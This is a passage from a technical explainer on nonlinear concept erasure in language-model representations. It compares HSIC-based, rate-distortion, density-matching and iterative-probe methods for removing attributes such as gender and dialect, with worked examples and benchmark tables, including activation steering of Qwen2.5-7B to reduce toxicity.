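If the erased vectors were independent of dialect, about one test in twenty would reject independence at any sample size. With only 1,000 tweets per test, the erasure would have looked complete, but with 5,000, the tests detect the remaining dependence in at least half of the subsamples.

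## How do erasers that minimise HSIC work?

An encoder trained only to lower the HSIC between its output Z and the concept C could map every input to the same vector. An HSIC eraser therefore needs a second loss term that rewards keeping information, and the two main methods use different ones. Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, rewards a high HSIC between Z and the variables that should remain predictable from it. The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. Both methods train small networks on vectors that a language model has already computed, and estimate HSIC with random Fourier features.

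### Obliviator's encoder

Obliviator works in rounds. Round i starts from a representation Xᵢ, where X₁ is the original representation X, and trains a new encoder with one hidden layer of 256 units. The encoder's output Zᵢ should minimise

HSIC(Zᵢ, C) − a·HSIC(Zᵢ, X) − b·HSIC(Zᵢ, Xᵢ) − t·HSIC(Zᵢ, Y)

Y is the label of a task to preserve, such as profession. Akbari and colleagues call erasure that uses Y "supervised" and set the weights to a = 0.02, b = 0.05 and t = 4. For unsupervised erasure, they omit the last term and set a = 0.05 and b = 0.1.

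In the coin-flip example, suppose the task is to predict x₁. With the Gaussian kernel from the four-point calculation, an encoder that drops x₂ lowers HSIC with C from 1/64 to 0 and raises HSIC with the task label from 3/64 to 4/64. HSIC with the input falls from 19/256 to 12/256, but its weight is small, so the loss still goes down. Without the task label, dropping either bit lowers the loss by the same amount, so an unsupervised encoder may discard x₁, which is the bit needed for the task.

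Akbari and colleagues keep X and Xᵢ in the loss even when Y is available because HSIC is a sum over many separate patterns of dependence, each linking one function of Zᵢ to one function of the other variable. The optimiser uses only the total, so it can remove a weak pattern if doing so lowers HSIC with C by a larger amount. A pattern that contributes little to HSIC with Y may contribute more to HSIC with X or Xᵢ, so including all three makes it more likely to be preserved. X also stays the same from round to round, while Xᵢ changes and may encode some of the useful information more faintly.

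Because X contains the concept C, rewarding dependence on X also rewards keeping C. When Akbari and colleagues made a and b very large, erasure took more rounds and the trade-off between utility and leakage became slightly worse.

### Realigning the representation

After training the encoder, Obliviator replaces Zᵢ with a new set of coordinates. Let φ be the random Fourier features of Zᵢ, of which Akbari and colleagues use 1,500. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum wᵀφ, where w has length 1 and maximises

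‖Cov(Xᵢ, φ)w‖² + 0.2·‖Cov(X, φ)w‖² + 3·‖Cov(Y, φ)w‖²

subject to Cov(C, φ)w = 0. Here Xᵢ, X, Y and C stand for their own kernel features, and the weights are those for supervised erasure. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of a single matrix, so this step needs no gradient descent. Obliviator divides each eigenvalue by the largest one and keeps the eigenvectors above a threshold, which is 0.0001 for the BERT vectors of the biographies. The resulting coordinates form Xᵢ₊₁, the input to the next round.

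For a two-valued concept, the constraint rules out one direction, the difference between the class means in feature space, which is also the direction that kernel SAL deletes. Every coordinate of Xᵢ₊₁ then has zero covariance with C on the training data, so Xᵢ₊₁ linearly guards C there. The method computes Xᵢ₊₁ from Zᵢ alone, so Xᵢ₊₁ can't contain more information about C than Zᵢ did.

This step cannot replace the encoder because it has the same weakness as kernel SAL. Suppose we apply it directly to the coin-flip points, with degree-2 polynomial features for φ, linear kernels for the other variables and x₁ as the task label. The feature √2·x₁ then has eigenvalue 8.4 and √2·x₂ has eigenvalue 2.4. Any threshold below 0.29 keeps both features, and C can still be recovered from their product.

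The new coordinates can even make leftover information easier to find. Akbari and colleagues' neural networks at first could not predict a concept that a support vector machine could, but they were able to after this step had reduced the dimension. This may help Obliviator, because the next encoder can more easily remove a dependence that its kernel detects clearly.

### Why Obliviator repeats the two steps

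Akbari and colleagues expected that training one encoder to completion would give a poor solution, because the terms of its loss conflict. They tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies by training a single encoder, with either one or four hidden layers, without the eigenvalue step. Accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and began to oscillate before gender accuracy reached chance. The full method reduced gender accuracy to chance and preserved more profession accuracy as it did so.

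They therefore keep the training in each round short. For the biographies, it lasts 30 iterations in the first round and 25 in later ones. They argue that even a random projection would preserve most of the useful information in such vectors, so an encoder does not need long training to do the same. Each round also yields a usable representation, so the user can stop at any level of leakage. Most of the running time goes to the final drop in the adversary's accuracy. Unsupervised erasure of gender from the BERT vectors took 483 seconds, including 324 to lower that accuracy from 60% to chance. With BERT fine-tuned to predict profession, it took 4,364 seconds, including 4,226 to lower the accuracy from 63% to chance.

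The experiment doesn't show that HSIC training has to proceed in rounds. Simai and colleagues minimise HSIC with the concept in a single training run and reduce gender-prediction accuracy on BERT vectors to 54.7%, one point above the majority-class rate. Perhaps Obliviator's preservation terms cause the difficulty, because they partly reward keeping the concept.

### The size of the output

The number of eigenvectors above the threshold determines how many coordinates the erased vector has. At one intermediate stage on fine-tuned BERT vectors, when gender accuracy was about 60% and profession accuracy about 85%, the erased vectors had only three coordinates, down from 768.

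A separate classifier can use three coordinates as easily as 768, but the later layers of the language model need all 768. Avitan and colleagues note that this rules out activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a vector inside a running model with an edited one and observes how the model's output changes. A researcher would have to train another network to map Obliviator's output to 768 coordinates before putting it back into BERT, much as Ravfogel and colleagues did for their kernel features.

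### A decoder that receives the concept

The conditional autoencoder has two parts. The encoder e turns a representation x into a code z = e(x) of 512 numbers, which is the erased representation. The decoder d takes this code together with a concept value c and returns a vector of the original size. Simai and colleagues train both networks at once to minimise

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(x), C)

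where c is the true concept value of each training example. There is no adversary and no task label. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Simai and colleagues use λ = 5 for their main setting on all three benchmarks.

The decoder receives c separately, so the code can omit the concept without making the reconstruction worse. An ordinary autoencoder would have to store the concept in its code to rebuild x. In the coin-flip example, the encoder can return x₁ alone. Since x₂ = C·x₁, the decoder d(z, c) = (z, cz) rebuilds both coordinates exactly. The code is also independent of C, so both terms of the loss are zero.

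### Reconstruction as a measure of preservation

Simai and colleagues want Z to be independent of C and, subject to that, to have the highest possible mutual information with X. Reconstruction given the concept is the right measure for this purpose. Because Z is a function of X, adding C to X tells us nothing more about Z, so I(X;Z) = I(X,C;Z). The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z | C) = I(C;Z) + H(X | C) − H(X | Z,C)

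where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the information about the concept that Z retains, which is zero under independence. The second does not depend on the eraser. Only H(X | Z,C) remains, the uncertainty about X for someone who has both the code and the concept, which are exactly the decoder's two inputs. Among codes independent of C, the one that retains the most information about X is therefore the one that minimises this uncertainty. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly, the uncertainty is zero and no deterministic code independent of C can retain more. Simai and colleagues state these results for discrete variables, to avoid the complications of entropy for continuous ones.

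The formula also shows why the decoder should receive c. Rewarding all of I(X;Z) would also reward leakage, I(C;Z). When the decoder is given c, reconstruction rewards only the information Z carries about X beyond the concept.

HSIC is a less reliable measure of the information Z shares with X. Simai and colleagues prove that no function converts HSIC with fixed Gaussian kernels into mutual information. They take two pairs of variables with different mutual information and shrink the second variable in each pair until both pairs have the same HSIC. Shrinking a variable doesn't change its mutual information with the other, so one HSIC value corresponds to two values of mutual information. They still accept HSIC as a penalty on the information Z shares with the concept, because the target there is zero, and HSIC and mutual information reach zero together.

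Obliviator rescales its vectors, which prevents this trick. Simai and colleagues reply that rescaling does not in general give all directions equal variance, so HSIC can still favour some information over other information. Suppose the content to preserve is two independent signs, u and v, stored as the coordinates 3u and v. Compare a code that keeps only u with the code (u, v)/√2, which keeps both. Both codes have length 1. With linear kernels, HSIC with the input is 9 for the first code and 5 for the second. With Gaussian kernels whose bandwidths follow the median heuristic, the values are 0.038 and 0.034. In both cases, HSIC is higher for the code that has lost half the information. Reconstruction error ranks the two codes correctly, with a squared error of 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

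But squared error does not measure lost information either, except when it is zero. Losing v gives an error of 1 and losing u gives an error of 9, though each is one bit. When λ forces the autoencoder to discard something, it tends to discard content that has little variance, however useful that content may be.

Keeping the most information also doesn't guarantee that a particular task will still be possible. In the coin-flip example, the codes x₁ and x₂ both allow perfect reconstruction given C. If the task is to predict x₁, the first code is enough, but the second is useless because x₁ = C·x₂ and the user of the code no longer has C. Obliviator can use task labels to choose between the codes, while the autoencoder's loss has no term for the task.

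### Converting a representation

The decoder can also change a representation's concept value. Encoding x and then decoding the result with c′ instead of the true value gives the converted representation d(e(x), c′). In the coin-flip example with the code x₁, converting (1, 1) from C = +1 to C = −1 gives (1, −1).

With the code x₂, the same conversion would give (−1, 1). The training loss is zero in both cases, so we cannot tell from the data which conversion is right. To prove that conversion is exact, Simai and colleagues have to assume that no rearrangement of the non-concept content leaves its distribution unchanged. The assumption, which they call mild, holds for a discrete variable whose values all have different probabilities. It always fails for a continuous variable, because swapping each value with the one at the opposite percentile (the 10th with the 90th, for example) leaves the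 distribution unchanged. Representations are continuous, so the evidence for conversion has to come from experiments.

Simai and colleagues tested conversion directly on synthetic vectors, which they generated from three Gaussian coordinates and a four-valued concept, so they knew what each converted vector should be. When the concept was independent of the coordinates, the squared error of conversion was 0.011, compared with 1.53 for leaving the vector unchanged. When one of the coordinates fully determined the concept, the error rose to 0.206. The networks evidently tended to find the intended conversion even though the assumption did not hold.

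After conversion, a gender classifier trained on the original BERT vectors of the biographies labelled 99.9% of the women's vectors as male. A profession classifier trained in the same way was 78.2% accurate on the converted vectors. But mean matching, which only shifts the average of one class to that of the other, achieved almost identical figures. On vectors from DeepSeek and LLaMA, it preserved profession slightly better than the autoencoder did.

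Conversion can also return erased vectors of the original size. Decoding every code with the same value c′ makes the output depend only on the code, so it can't reveal more about the concept than the code does. Simai and colleagues converted BERT vectors in this way, and a new classifier trained on them predicted profession with about 80% accuracy, nearly as well as from the original vectors. They report only 72% from the erased codes at λ = 5. Since converted vectors can't contain more information than their codes, the model in the conversion test probably erased less gender information, although a difference between the classifiers may also have contributed.

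### Detoxifying Qwen2.5-7B

The most practical test of conversion used the language model Qwen2.5-7B and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with toxicity scores. Simai and colleagues labelled an opening toxic if its score was at least 0.5 and non-toxic if it was at most 0.25. They trained the autoencoder on the model's final hidden state at the last token of each opening. This state goes straight into the layer that predicts the next token. They then changed the hidden state at every step while the model wrote 20 tokens for each of 1,000 held-out openings.

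Replacing each state h with d(e(h), c′) ruined the text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the original model finds a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the states without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. Simai and colleagues therefore added only the difference between two decodings to the original state:

h′ = h + β·[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

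They set c to toxic and c′ to non-toxic for every state, so they didn't need to classify states while generating. The error common to both decodings cancels out, and β controls the strength of the change.

Stronger steering makes text less toxic but also moves it away from the subject of the opening. To compare methods fairly, Simai and colleagues varied the strength of each and grouped the results by topicality, the similarity between an opening and its continuation. They tested mean matching, MiMiC and activation addition, which adds a fixed vector to the state.

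| Method and strength | Topicality | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.387 | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Mean matching, 1.5 | 0.358 | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| Activation addition, 1 | 0.335 | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| MiMiC, 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| Autoencoder, β = 1 | 0.352 | 0.074 | 3.81 |
| Activation addition, 1.5 | 0.301 | 0.047 | 4.98 |
| MiMiC, 0.9 | 0.302 | 0.034 | 5.28 |
| Autoencoder, β = 2 | 0.303 | 0.037 | 4.77 |
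| Activation addition, 2 | 0.264 | 0.029 | 6.60 |
| MiMiC, 1.25 | 0.266 | 0.018 | 7.66 |
| Autoencoder, β = 3 | 0.263 | 0.018 | 6.86 |

The autoencoder more than halved toxicity at β = 1 with little loss of fluency. At each level of topicality, its toxicity was about the same as MiMiC's and its perplexity was 3% to 10% lower. The differences in toxicity near topicality 0.35 are too small to rank the best three methods, especially as the table gives no error bars. Small numerical differences can also change the generated text. When Simai and colleagues ran the unmodified model on two types of graphics processor, 232 of the 1,000 continuations differed, so they compare only results from the same run.

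In a similar test of gender on Llama-2-7B, activation addition did about as well as the autoencoder. It made the target gender's words more likely than the other gender's in 92.6% of cases, with a perplexity of 2.36. The autoencoder did so in 89.5% of cases with β = 1 (perplexity 2.46) and 94.8% with β = 1.5 (perplexity 2.65).

Simai and colleagues also argue that the autoencoder hides the original concept better from an attacker who knows the method. MiMiC's map is invertible. New classifiers could predict the original toxicity label from MiMiC's output with 71.3% accuracy, and with 84.9% after the researchers inverted the map. Replacement by d(e(h), c′) has no inverse, and accuracy stayed at 77.1%. But replacement produced unusable text. The version in the table adds a correction to the original state, and Simai and colleagues do not report this test for it.

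### What the methods require

Both methods need a concept label for every training example, but neither needs one to erase the concept from new examples.

| | Obliviator | Conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels in training | optional | none |
| What the loss rewards | HSIC with the input, the previous iterate and the task label | reconstruction given the concept |
| Main settings | weights in both steps, eigenvalue threshold, kernel bandwidth, number of rounds | λ, code size, minimum bandwidth, number of epochs |
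| Size of erased vector | depends on the threshold | 512 |

The autoencoder is easier to tune because λ is the only weight to adjust. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 removes more gender information, but higher values remove little more. The reported results still depend on task labels, because Simai and colleagues train each configuration five times and report the run with the largest difference between utility and leakage, which requires task labels to calculate.

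They also report that the autoencoder trains faster. It took 549 seconds on the BERT biographies, while 15 rounds of Obliviator took 1,506 seconds on the same hardware. The comparison depends on how one runs Obliviator, because Akbari and colleagues completed unsupervised erasure on BERT vectors of the biographies in 483 seconds on an older graphics card.

Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that precise concept labels may not exist, or may differ between cultures. Another model could supply the labels, but the researchers did not study how labelling errors would affect erasure. They also concede that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

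Simai and colleagues give a guarantee, but it applies only to codes that are exactly independent of the concept and allow perfect reconstruction. They state that training on a finite sample may not produce such a code. In their permutation tests on the tweets, the learned codes were not independent of dialect.

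## How do rate-distortion and density-matching erasers work?

Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder train an eraser by penalising dependence on the concept. Two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, instead control how widely the vectors of each class spread out. The idea is that a classifier can't easily identify a class whose members share no common direction. LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger used to remove gender from GloVe vectors, matches the classes' distributions using MMD, but its eraser can only delete directions.

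### The coding rate

FaRM and KRaM measure spread with the coding rate, a quantity from lossy data compression. It is the number of bits per vector needed to store a set of vectors if the decoder may make an average squared error of ε². For n vectors of dimension d, the rows of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)S), with S = ZᵀZ/n

The matrix S contains the average product of every pair of coordinates. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each contributes ½ log₂(1 + ds/ε²) bits, where s is the mean square of the vectors' components along it. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020) notes that one can derive the formula by packing balls of radius ε into the space that the vectors span.

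The four coin-flip points (±1, ±1) have mean square 1 in both directions. With ε² = 2/3, d/ε² = 3, so their rate is ½(log₂ 4 + log₂ 4) = 2 bits. The class C = +1 contains only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on a diagonal. Their mean square is 2 along this diagonal and 0 across it, so their rate is ½ log₂ 7, or about 1.40 bits. Two copies of (1, 1) would have the same rate, because the formula measures spread from the origin, not from the class mean.

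Yu and colleagues used the rate to train classifiers. They maximise R − Rᶜ, where Rᶜ is the average of the class rates, weighted by class size. This makes each class compact and different classes uncorrelated. The 2026 book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still presents this difference as the mark of a good representation, but an eraser needs the opposite, a representation in which the classes are hard to tell apart.

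### FaRM

FaRM, short for Fairness-aware Rate Maximization, comes from Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*. A network with several layers maps each representation to a new vector, rescales it to a fixed length r, and learns to maximise

Rᶜ(Z) + R(Z)

The first term spreads out the vectors within each class, and the second is meant to preserve information by keeping the whole set spread out. If the vectors' length were not fixed, the network could raise both terms by lengthening every vector.

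Because the length is fixed, the mean squares in all directions add up to r². The logarithm is concave, so a class reaches its highest rate when its mean square is r²/d in every direction. Its mean vector then has length at most r/√d, which is about 6% of r in 300 dimensions. If the women's vectors originally shared a strong component in one direction, the network has to remove most of it.

On GloVe vectors, FaRM lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 53.9%, while the linear method INLP lowered it only to 86.3%. But the correlation between the vectors' similarities and the SimLex-999 ratings fell from 0.374 to 0.242. On BERT vectors of the biographies, gender accuracy fell from 99.6% to 55.6%, and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 55.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggest that the correlation between gender and profession caused the drop in profession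 accuracy. They also mention that shallower networks or shorter training preserved profession but left much of the gender information in place.

They offer a second version for users who know the task in advance. It fine-tunes BERT on the task and adds 0.01 · (Rᶜ − R) to the objective. Because the log-determinant is concave, Rᶜ never exceeds R, and the two are equal only when every class has the same matrix S. The added term therefore penalises differences between these matrices, but it is also at its optimum when all the vectors are identical. When they tried this term on GloVe without a task, gender accuracy fell to 49.8%, but the vectors retained only two of their 300 dimensions.

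When FaRM was trained with a target task, the results were mixed. For sentiment on the DIAL tweets, an attacker's F1 score on dialect was 0.2 points above the majority baseline, compared with 18.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. For profession on the biographies, the attacker's F1 score on gender was 7.4 points above the baseline with FaRM and 8.3 without it, so most of the reduction came from fine-tuning for profession.

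### KRaM

FaRM needs separate classes, so it can handle a continuous concept such as age only after dividing it into bins. KRaM, the Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer of Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, replaces class membership with a table K of similarities between concept labels:

R(Z|K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ ⊙ K)

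The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each inner product between two vectors is multiplied by the similarity of their labels. With two vectors of length 1, inner product s, label similarity k and c = d/(nε²), the determinant is

(1 + c)² − c²k²s²

It is largest when the vectors are at right angles, and the reward for moving them towards right angles grows with k². For a categorical concept, k is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, so only pairs from the same class affect the result. For a continuous concept, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel. Two people aged 30 and 31 then have a similarity near 1, so training pushes their vectors apart. The similarity for people aged 30 and 70 may be close to 0, so their vectors can be alike. The same method works for a vector of labels, such as scores for how strongly a comment refers to each of six religious categories.

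KRaM's kernel acts on the labels, whereas the kernel in Kernelized Concept Erasure acts on the representations. The vectors enter KRaM's objective only through ordinary inner products. All of the eraser's nonlinearity comes from the network that produces Z.

Maximising R(Z|K) alone also increases the overall rate R(Z), and the classes may simply move apart as they expand. Minimising R(Z) at the same time squeezes all the vectors together and destroys other information. KRaM therefore aims to keep the overall rate at its original value, b = R(X). An exact constraint hindered training, so the objective is

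R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|

On GloVe, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that gender became easier to predict when they increased λ or set a target above b.

### Does a maximal rate imply independence?

Neither objective can distinguish complete erasure from complete failure. In the coin-flip example, a network can send the two points with C = +1 to (√2, 0) and (0, √2). If it sends the other two points to the same places, the output is independent of C. If it sends them to (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2), the sign of z₁ + z₂ gives C every time. The scores are identical:

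| Output | Rᶜ | R(Z) | R(Z\|K) | Can an attacker recover C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1.40 | 2 | 2 | yes, from the product |
| Both classes in the same places | 2 | 2 | 2.64 | no |
| Classes in opposite places | 2 | 2 | 2.64 | yes, with a linear classifier |

In both cases, FaRM's objective rises from 3.40 bits to 4, the maximum for vectors of this length. KRaM's constraint doesn't help, because R(Z) stays at its original 2 bits.

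For a categorical concept, the rates depend only on the class sizes and each class's matrix S. S does not include the averages of single coordinates, so a maximal rate does not even imply linear guardedness. S also does not include products of three coordinates. In the three-coin example, S is already the identity matrix for every class, although the product of the coordinates gives the concept exactly.

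KRaM is closely related to HSIC. When ε is large, maximising R(Z|K) is approximately the same as minimising the sum of (zᵢᵀzⱼ)²Kᵢⱼ² over all pairs of examples. Apart from centring, this sum is HSIC with a degree-2 polynomial kernel on the vectors, and this kernel is not characteristic.

The near-chance accuracies on GloVe suggest that training usually ends closer to the good outcome than to the bad one, but the objectives don't guarantee this. Akbari and colleagues report that nonlinear attackers can still partly recover concepts erased by either method.

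### What the objectives preserve

Both methods use the rate R(Z) to protect the remaining information, but the rate measures only how much space the vectors fill. For example, randomly reassigning the erased vectors of the women's biographies among the same women would leave every rate unchanged, yet a biography's vector would no longer reveal anything about the person's profession beyond what her gender does. A network may not easily learn such a shuffle, but the objective would not penalize it.

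Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use an alignment score to check what survives erasure. For each example, they find the k nearest neighbours before and after erasure and compute the share that appears in both sets. They set k to half the dataset, so random vectors score 0.5 on average. An eraser that changes nothing scores 1. In a test on synthetic vectors, they deleted directions one at a time and measured how accurately the remaining vectors predicted labels computed from the originals. The score's correlation with this accuracy was 0.99. With so many neighbours, however, the score measures coarse structure. It also penalizes a successful eraser if the original neighbours were close partly because they shared the concept.

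### KRaM's results

In these experiments the attacker was again a neural network. For continuous concepts, the measure of leakage is the attacker's mean squared error, so higher values mean less leakage.

| Data and concept | Attacker, before → after | Other information, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 100% → 52.6% | alignment 1 → 0.65 |
| DIAL tweets, dialect | 87.7% → 54.0% | sentiment accuracy 75.5% → 72.4% |
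| Synthetic vectors, a number from 0 to 1 | error 0.006 → 0.109 | alignment 1 → 0.67 |
| US communities, African-American share of population | error 0.030 → 0.104 | error on crime rate 0.046 → 0.069 |
| CelebA face photographs, make-up | 85.7% → 69.6% | no accuracy given |

The DIAL data here contain equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, so random guessing is right half the time. In the test with religion scores, which used vectors from GPT-3.5, accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

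On GloVe, KRaM did slightly better than FaRM, which lowered gender accuracy to 53.9% with the same alignment. Accuracy was 63.5% after Kernelized Concept Erasure, far below the 97% in that method's original evaluation. The vectors in the new test had rank 100, so perhaps they were kernel features rather than pre-images. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also trained erasers with four estimators of mutual information in place of the coding rate. One lowered gender accuracy to 50.2%, but all four reduced the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.70 to 0.19 or less, compared with 0.48 for KRaM.

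In the synthetic data, the continuous concept is uniform between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. An attacker with a higher error has overfitted, and the excess does not measure how much information is left. KRaM's 0.109 is therefore no better than the 0.084 of INLP applied to binned labels, though Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank KRaM first. The same doubt applies to the population data, where random vectors gave an error of 0.251, even though the best constant guess for a share between 0 and 1 cannot have an expected error above 0.25.

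### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger object that a network like those in FaRM and KRaM may damage unrelated information, and that it only becomes nearly impossible to invert through training. LEOPARD uses an orthogonal projection, which keeps r perpendicular directions and deletes the rest. They write it as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and train U to minimise

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + the sum of MMD² over all pairs of classes

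The first term keeps the columns of U only approximately perpendicular and of length 1, so a final step replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. The second term compares the classes after projection.

The method works much better if LEACE first removes the linear signal. In a test on the biographies that kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a neural network predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy without this step and 55.9% with it. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that MMD training doesn't explicitly equalise the class means, so strong linear signals can survive. The table shows their results with LEACE applied first, and results from their own runs of FaRM and KRaM.

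| Eraser on the biographies | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE alone | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Always guessing "male" gives a gender accuracy of 53.5%. The choice of rank r trades gender removal against profession accuracy, and no single value is best. Deleting the last 100 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by less than two points and profession accuracy by more than eleven. At similar gender accuracy, LEOPARD preserved profession much better than FaRM and KRaM did, so the correlation between gender and profession can't be the whole reason for their losses in profession accuracy. FaRM had the highest description length,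 237 kilobits compared with about 192 for LEOPARD at 150 dimensions, so gender was harder to learn from FaRM's vectors, even though the final attacker predicted it more accurately.

Classifiers trained on the projected vectors were also fairer. With 250 dimensions, the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.156 to 0.106. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

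An orthogonal projection preserves the distance between two vectors only if they do not differ in the deleted directions, although Saillenfest and Lemberger claim that orthogonality strictly preserves distances. Other pairs move closer together, and two vectors that differ only in the deleted directions become identical. On GloVe, the alignment score was 0.94 after LEACE alone. With 125 of 300 dimensions kept, it was 0.76, which was still better than FaRM's 0.67 and KRaM's 0.62. With 25 kept, it was 0.66.

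### When no projection is good enough

LEOPARD assumes that all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace, so removing that subspace would remove the concept. To succeed, it must find a set of directions in which the classes have the same joint distribution.

For Gaussian classes with equal means, the number of dimensions the projection can keep depends on D, the difference between the two covariance matrices. Every pair of kept directions u and v must satisfy uᵀDv = 0. By a standard result in linear algebra, the dimension of the largest such subspace is the number of zero eigenvalues of D plus the number of positive or negative eigenvalues, whichever is smaller. If D has no zero eigenvalues, the projection must delete at least half of the dimensions.

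A linear eraser may have to delete every dimension. Suppose that every coordinate is independent with mean 0, and has standard deviation 1 in one class and 2 in the other. All the eigenvalues of D then have the same sign, so the largest suitable subspace has dimension zero. With equally frequent classes, the best attacker identifies the class correctly 66% of the time from a single direction and 93% of the time from ten. A nonlinear eraser can remove the concept by rescaling every vector to length 1, because the direction of a vector has the same distribution in both classes. This keeps all the information in the direction.

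The tweets seem to be a milder case. On the balanced DIAL data, LEOPARD had to cut 300 dimensions to 15 to lower dialect accuracy to 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both reached 53.7% on dialect with 73.9% on sentiment. With 75 dimensions, LEOPARD nearly matched their sentiment accuracy, but its dialect accuracy was 73.3%.

Saillenfest and Lemberger consider it a limitation that their method, LEOPARD, uses only projections, and they plan to combine density matching with nonlinear maps. The projection's fixed rank prevents the representations from collapsing to a single vector, so a nonlinear map would need another safeguard.

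## Can a concept be erased by defeating one trained probe after another?

INLP repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes its direction. The same loop can use neural networks as the classifiers, but a neural network has no single direction to delete, so the eraser has to move each vector separately to a point where the network can no longer predict the vector's class.

### Moving vectors to the decision boundary

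Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, call their version Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP). In each round, they train a probe that gives every vector a score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. They then move each vector towards the decision boundary, where the score is zero:

x′ = x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear probe without an intercept, the formula is the same as INLP's projection, which moves the vector exactly onto the boundary. IGBP's probes have one hidden layer of ReLU units, so the score is piecewise linear, and the step lands on the boundary as long as the vector stays within the same linear piece.

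Iskander and colleagues derive the step from the loss ½f(x)². Cross-entropy would be a poor choice, because its gradient almost vanishes for the vectors that the probe classifies most confidently, and those have the furthest to move. Squaring the score also removes the concept label from the formula, so a user can erase the concept from a new vector by applying the stored probes in order, without knowing the vector's label. Since the fitted eraser's output depends only on x, it cannot add information about the concept to a new vector, whereas QLEACE can.

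In the coin-flip example, a probe with four ReLU units can compute |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is 2 when C = +1 and −2 when C = −1. One step then moves all four points to (0, 0), if we set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, as software usually does. This removes the concept, but it also removes both bits, when removing one would have been enough. The rank of the representations falls from two to zero, although Iskander and colleagues say that a nonlinear probe avoids such damage because it doesn't reduce the rank.

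The damage was much smaller on real data. The attacker in the table is a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel for GloVe, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units for the rest.

| Vectors and concept | Concept accuracy, before → after | Other information, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 100% → 69.9% | correlation with similarity ratings 0.400 → 0.387 |
| BERT biographies, gender | 99.3% → 69.7% | profession accuracy 79.9% → 78.8% |
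| RoBERTa biographies, gender | 97.3% → 65.7% | profession accuracy 79.1% → 77.5% |
| DIAL tweets, dialect | 75.7% → 56.5% | sentiment accuracy 73.9% → 72.9% |

INLP left gender accuracy at 94.4% on GloVe and 95.8% on the BERT biographies, so the nonlinear probes removed much more gender information. Classifiers trained on the erased vectors were also fairer. The typical gap in true positive rates fell from 15.6 to 9.9 points on the BERT biographies and from 30.2 to 9.2 on the tweets.

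But much of the gender information evidently remains. In another test on GloVe, Iskander and colleagues counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest words were originally male- or female-biased. Erasure reduced the correlation between these counts and the profession's original bias only from 0.85 to 0.60.

### Probes that use the wrong features

A probe may predict the concept partly from other content, and erasure then damages that content. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when that content is unnecessary for the prediction. They consider a representation in which some coordinates encode only the concept and predict it perfectly, while others encode only the task. If the task coordinates also separate the concept's classes for the examples closest to the boundary, a linear probe trained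 to maximise its margin will use both sets of coordinates, because this widens the margin.

Suppose m is a profession coordinate, g is a gender coordinate, and the probe computes g + 0.5m. Projecting onto the probe's decision boundary turns m into 0.8m − 0.4g and g into 0.2g − 0.4m. Both are multiples of 2m − g, so only that mixture remains. A profession classifier that used only m before erasure now depends on gender. Deleting g alone would have avoided this problem, but no later projection can separate m from g.

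Kumar and colleagues also prove that repeated linear projections shorten the vectors and can eventually reduce them to zero. Iskander and colleagues cite this as a weakness of INLP that IGBP overcomes. But the probes in their derivation have no intercepts, and for such probes every IGBP step also shortens the vector or leaves it unchanged. IGBP's advantage is that it moves different vectors in different directions, so a step need not delete the same direction from all of them.

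### Keeping edits close to real representations

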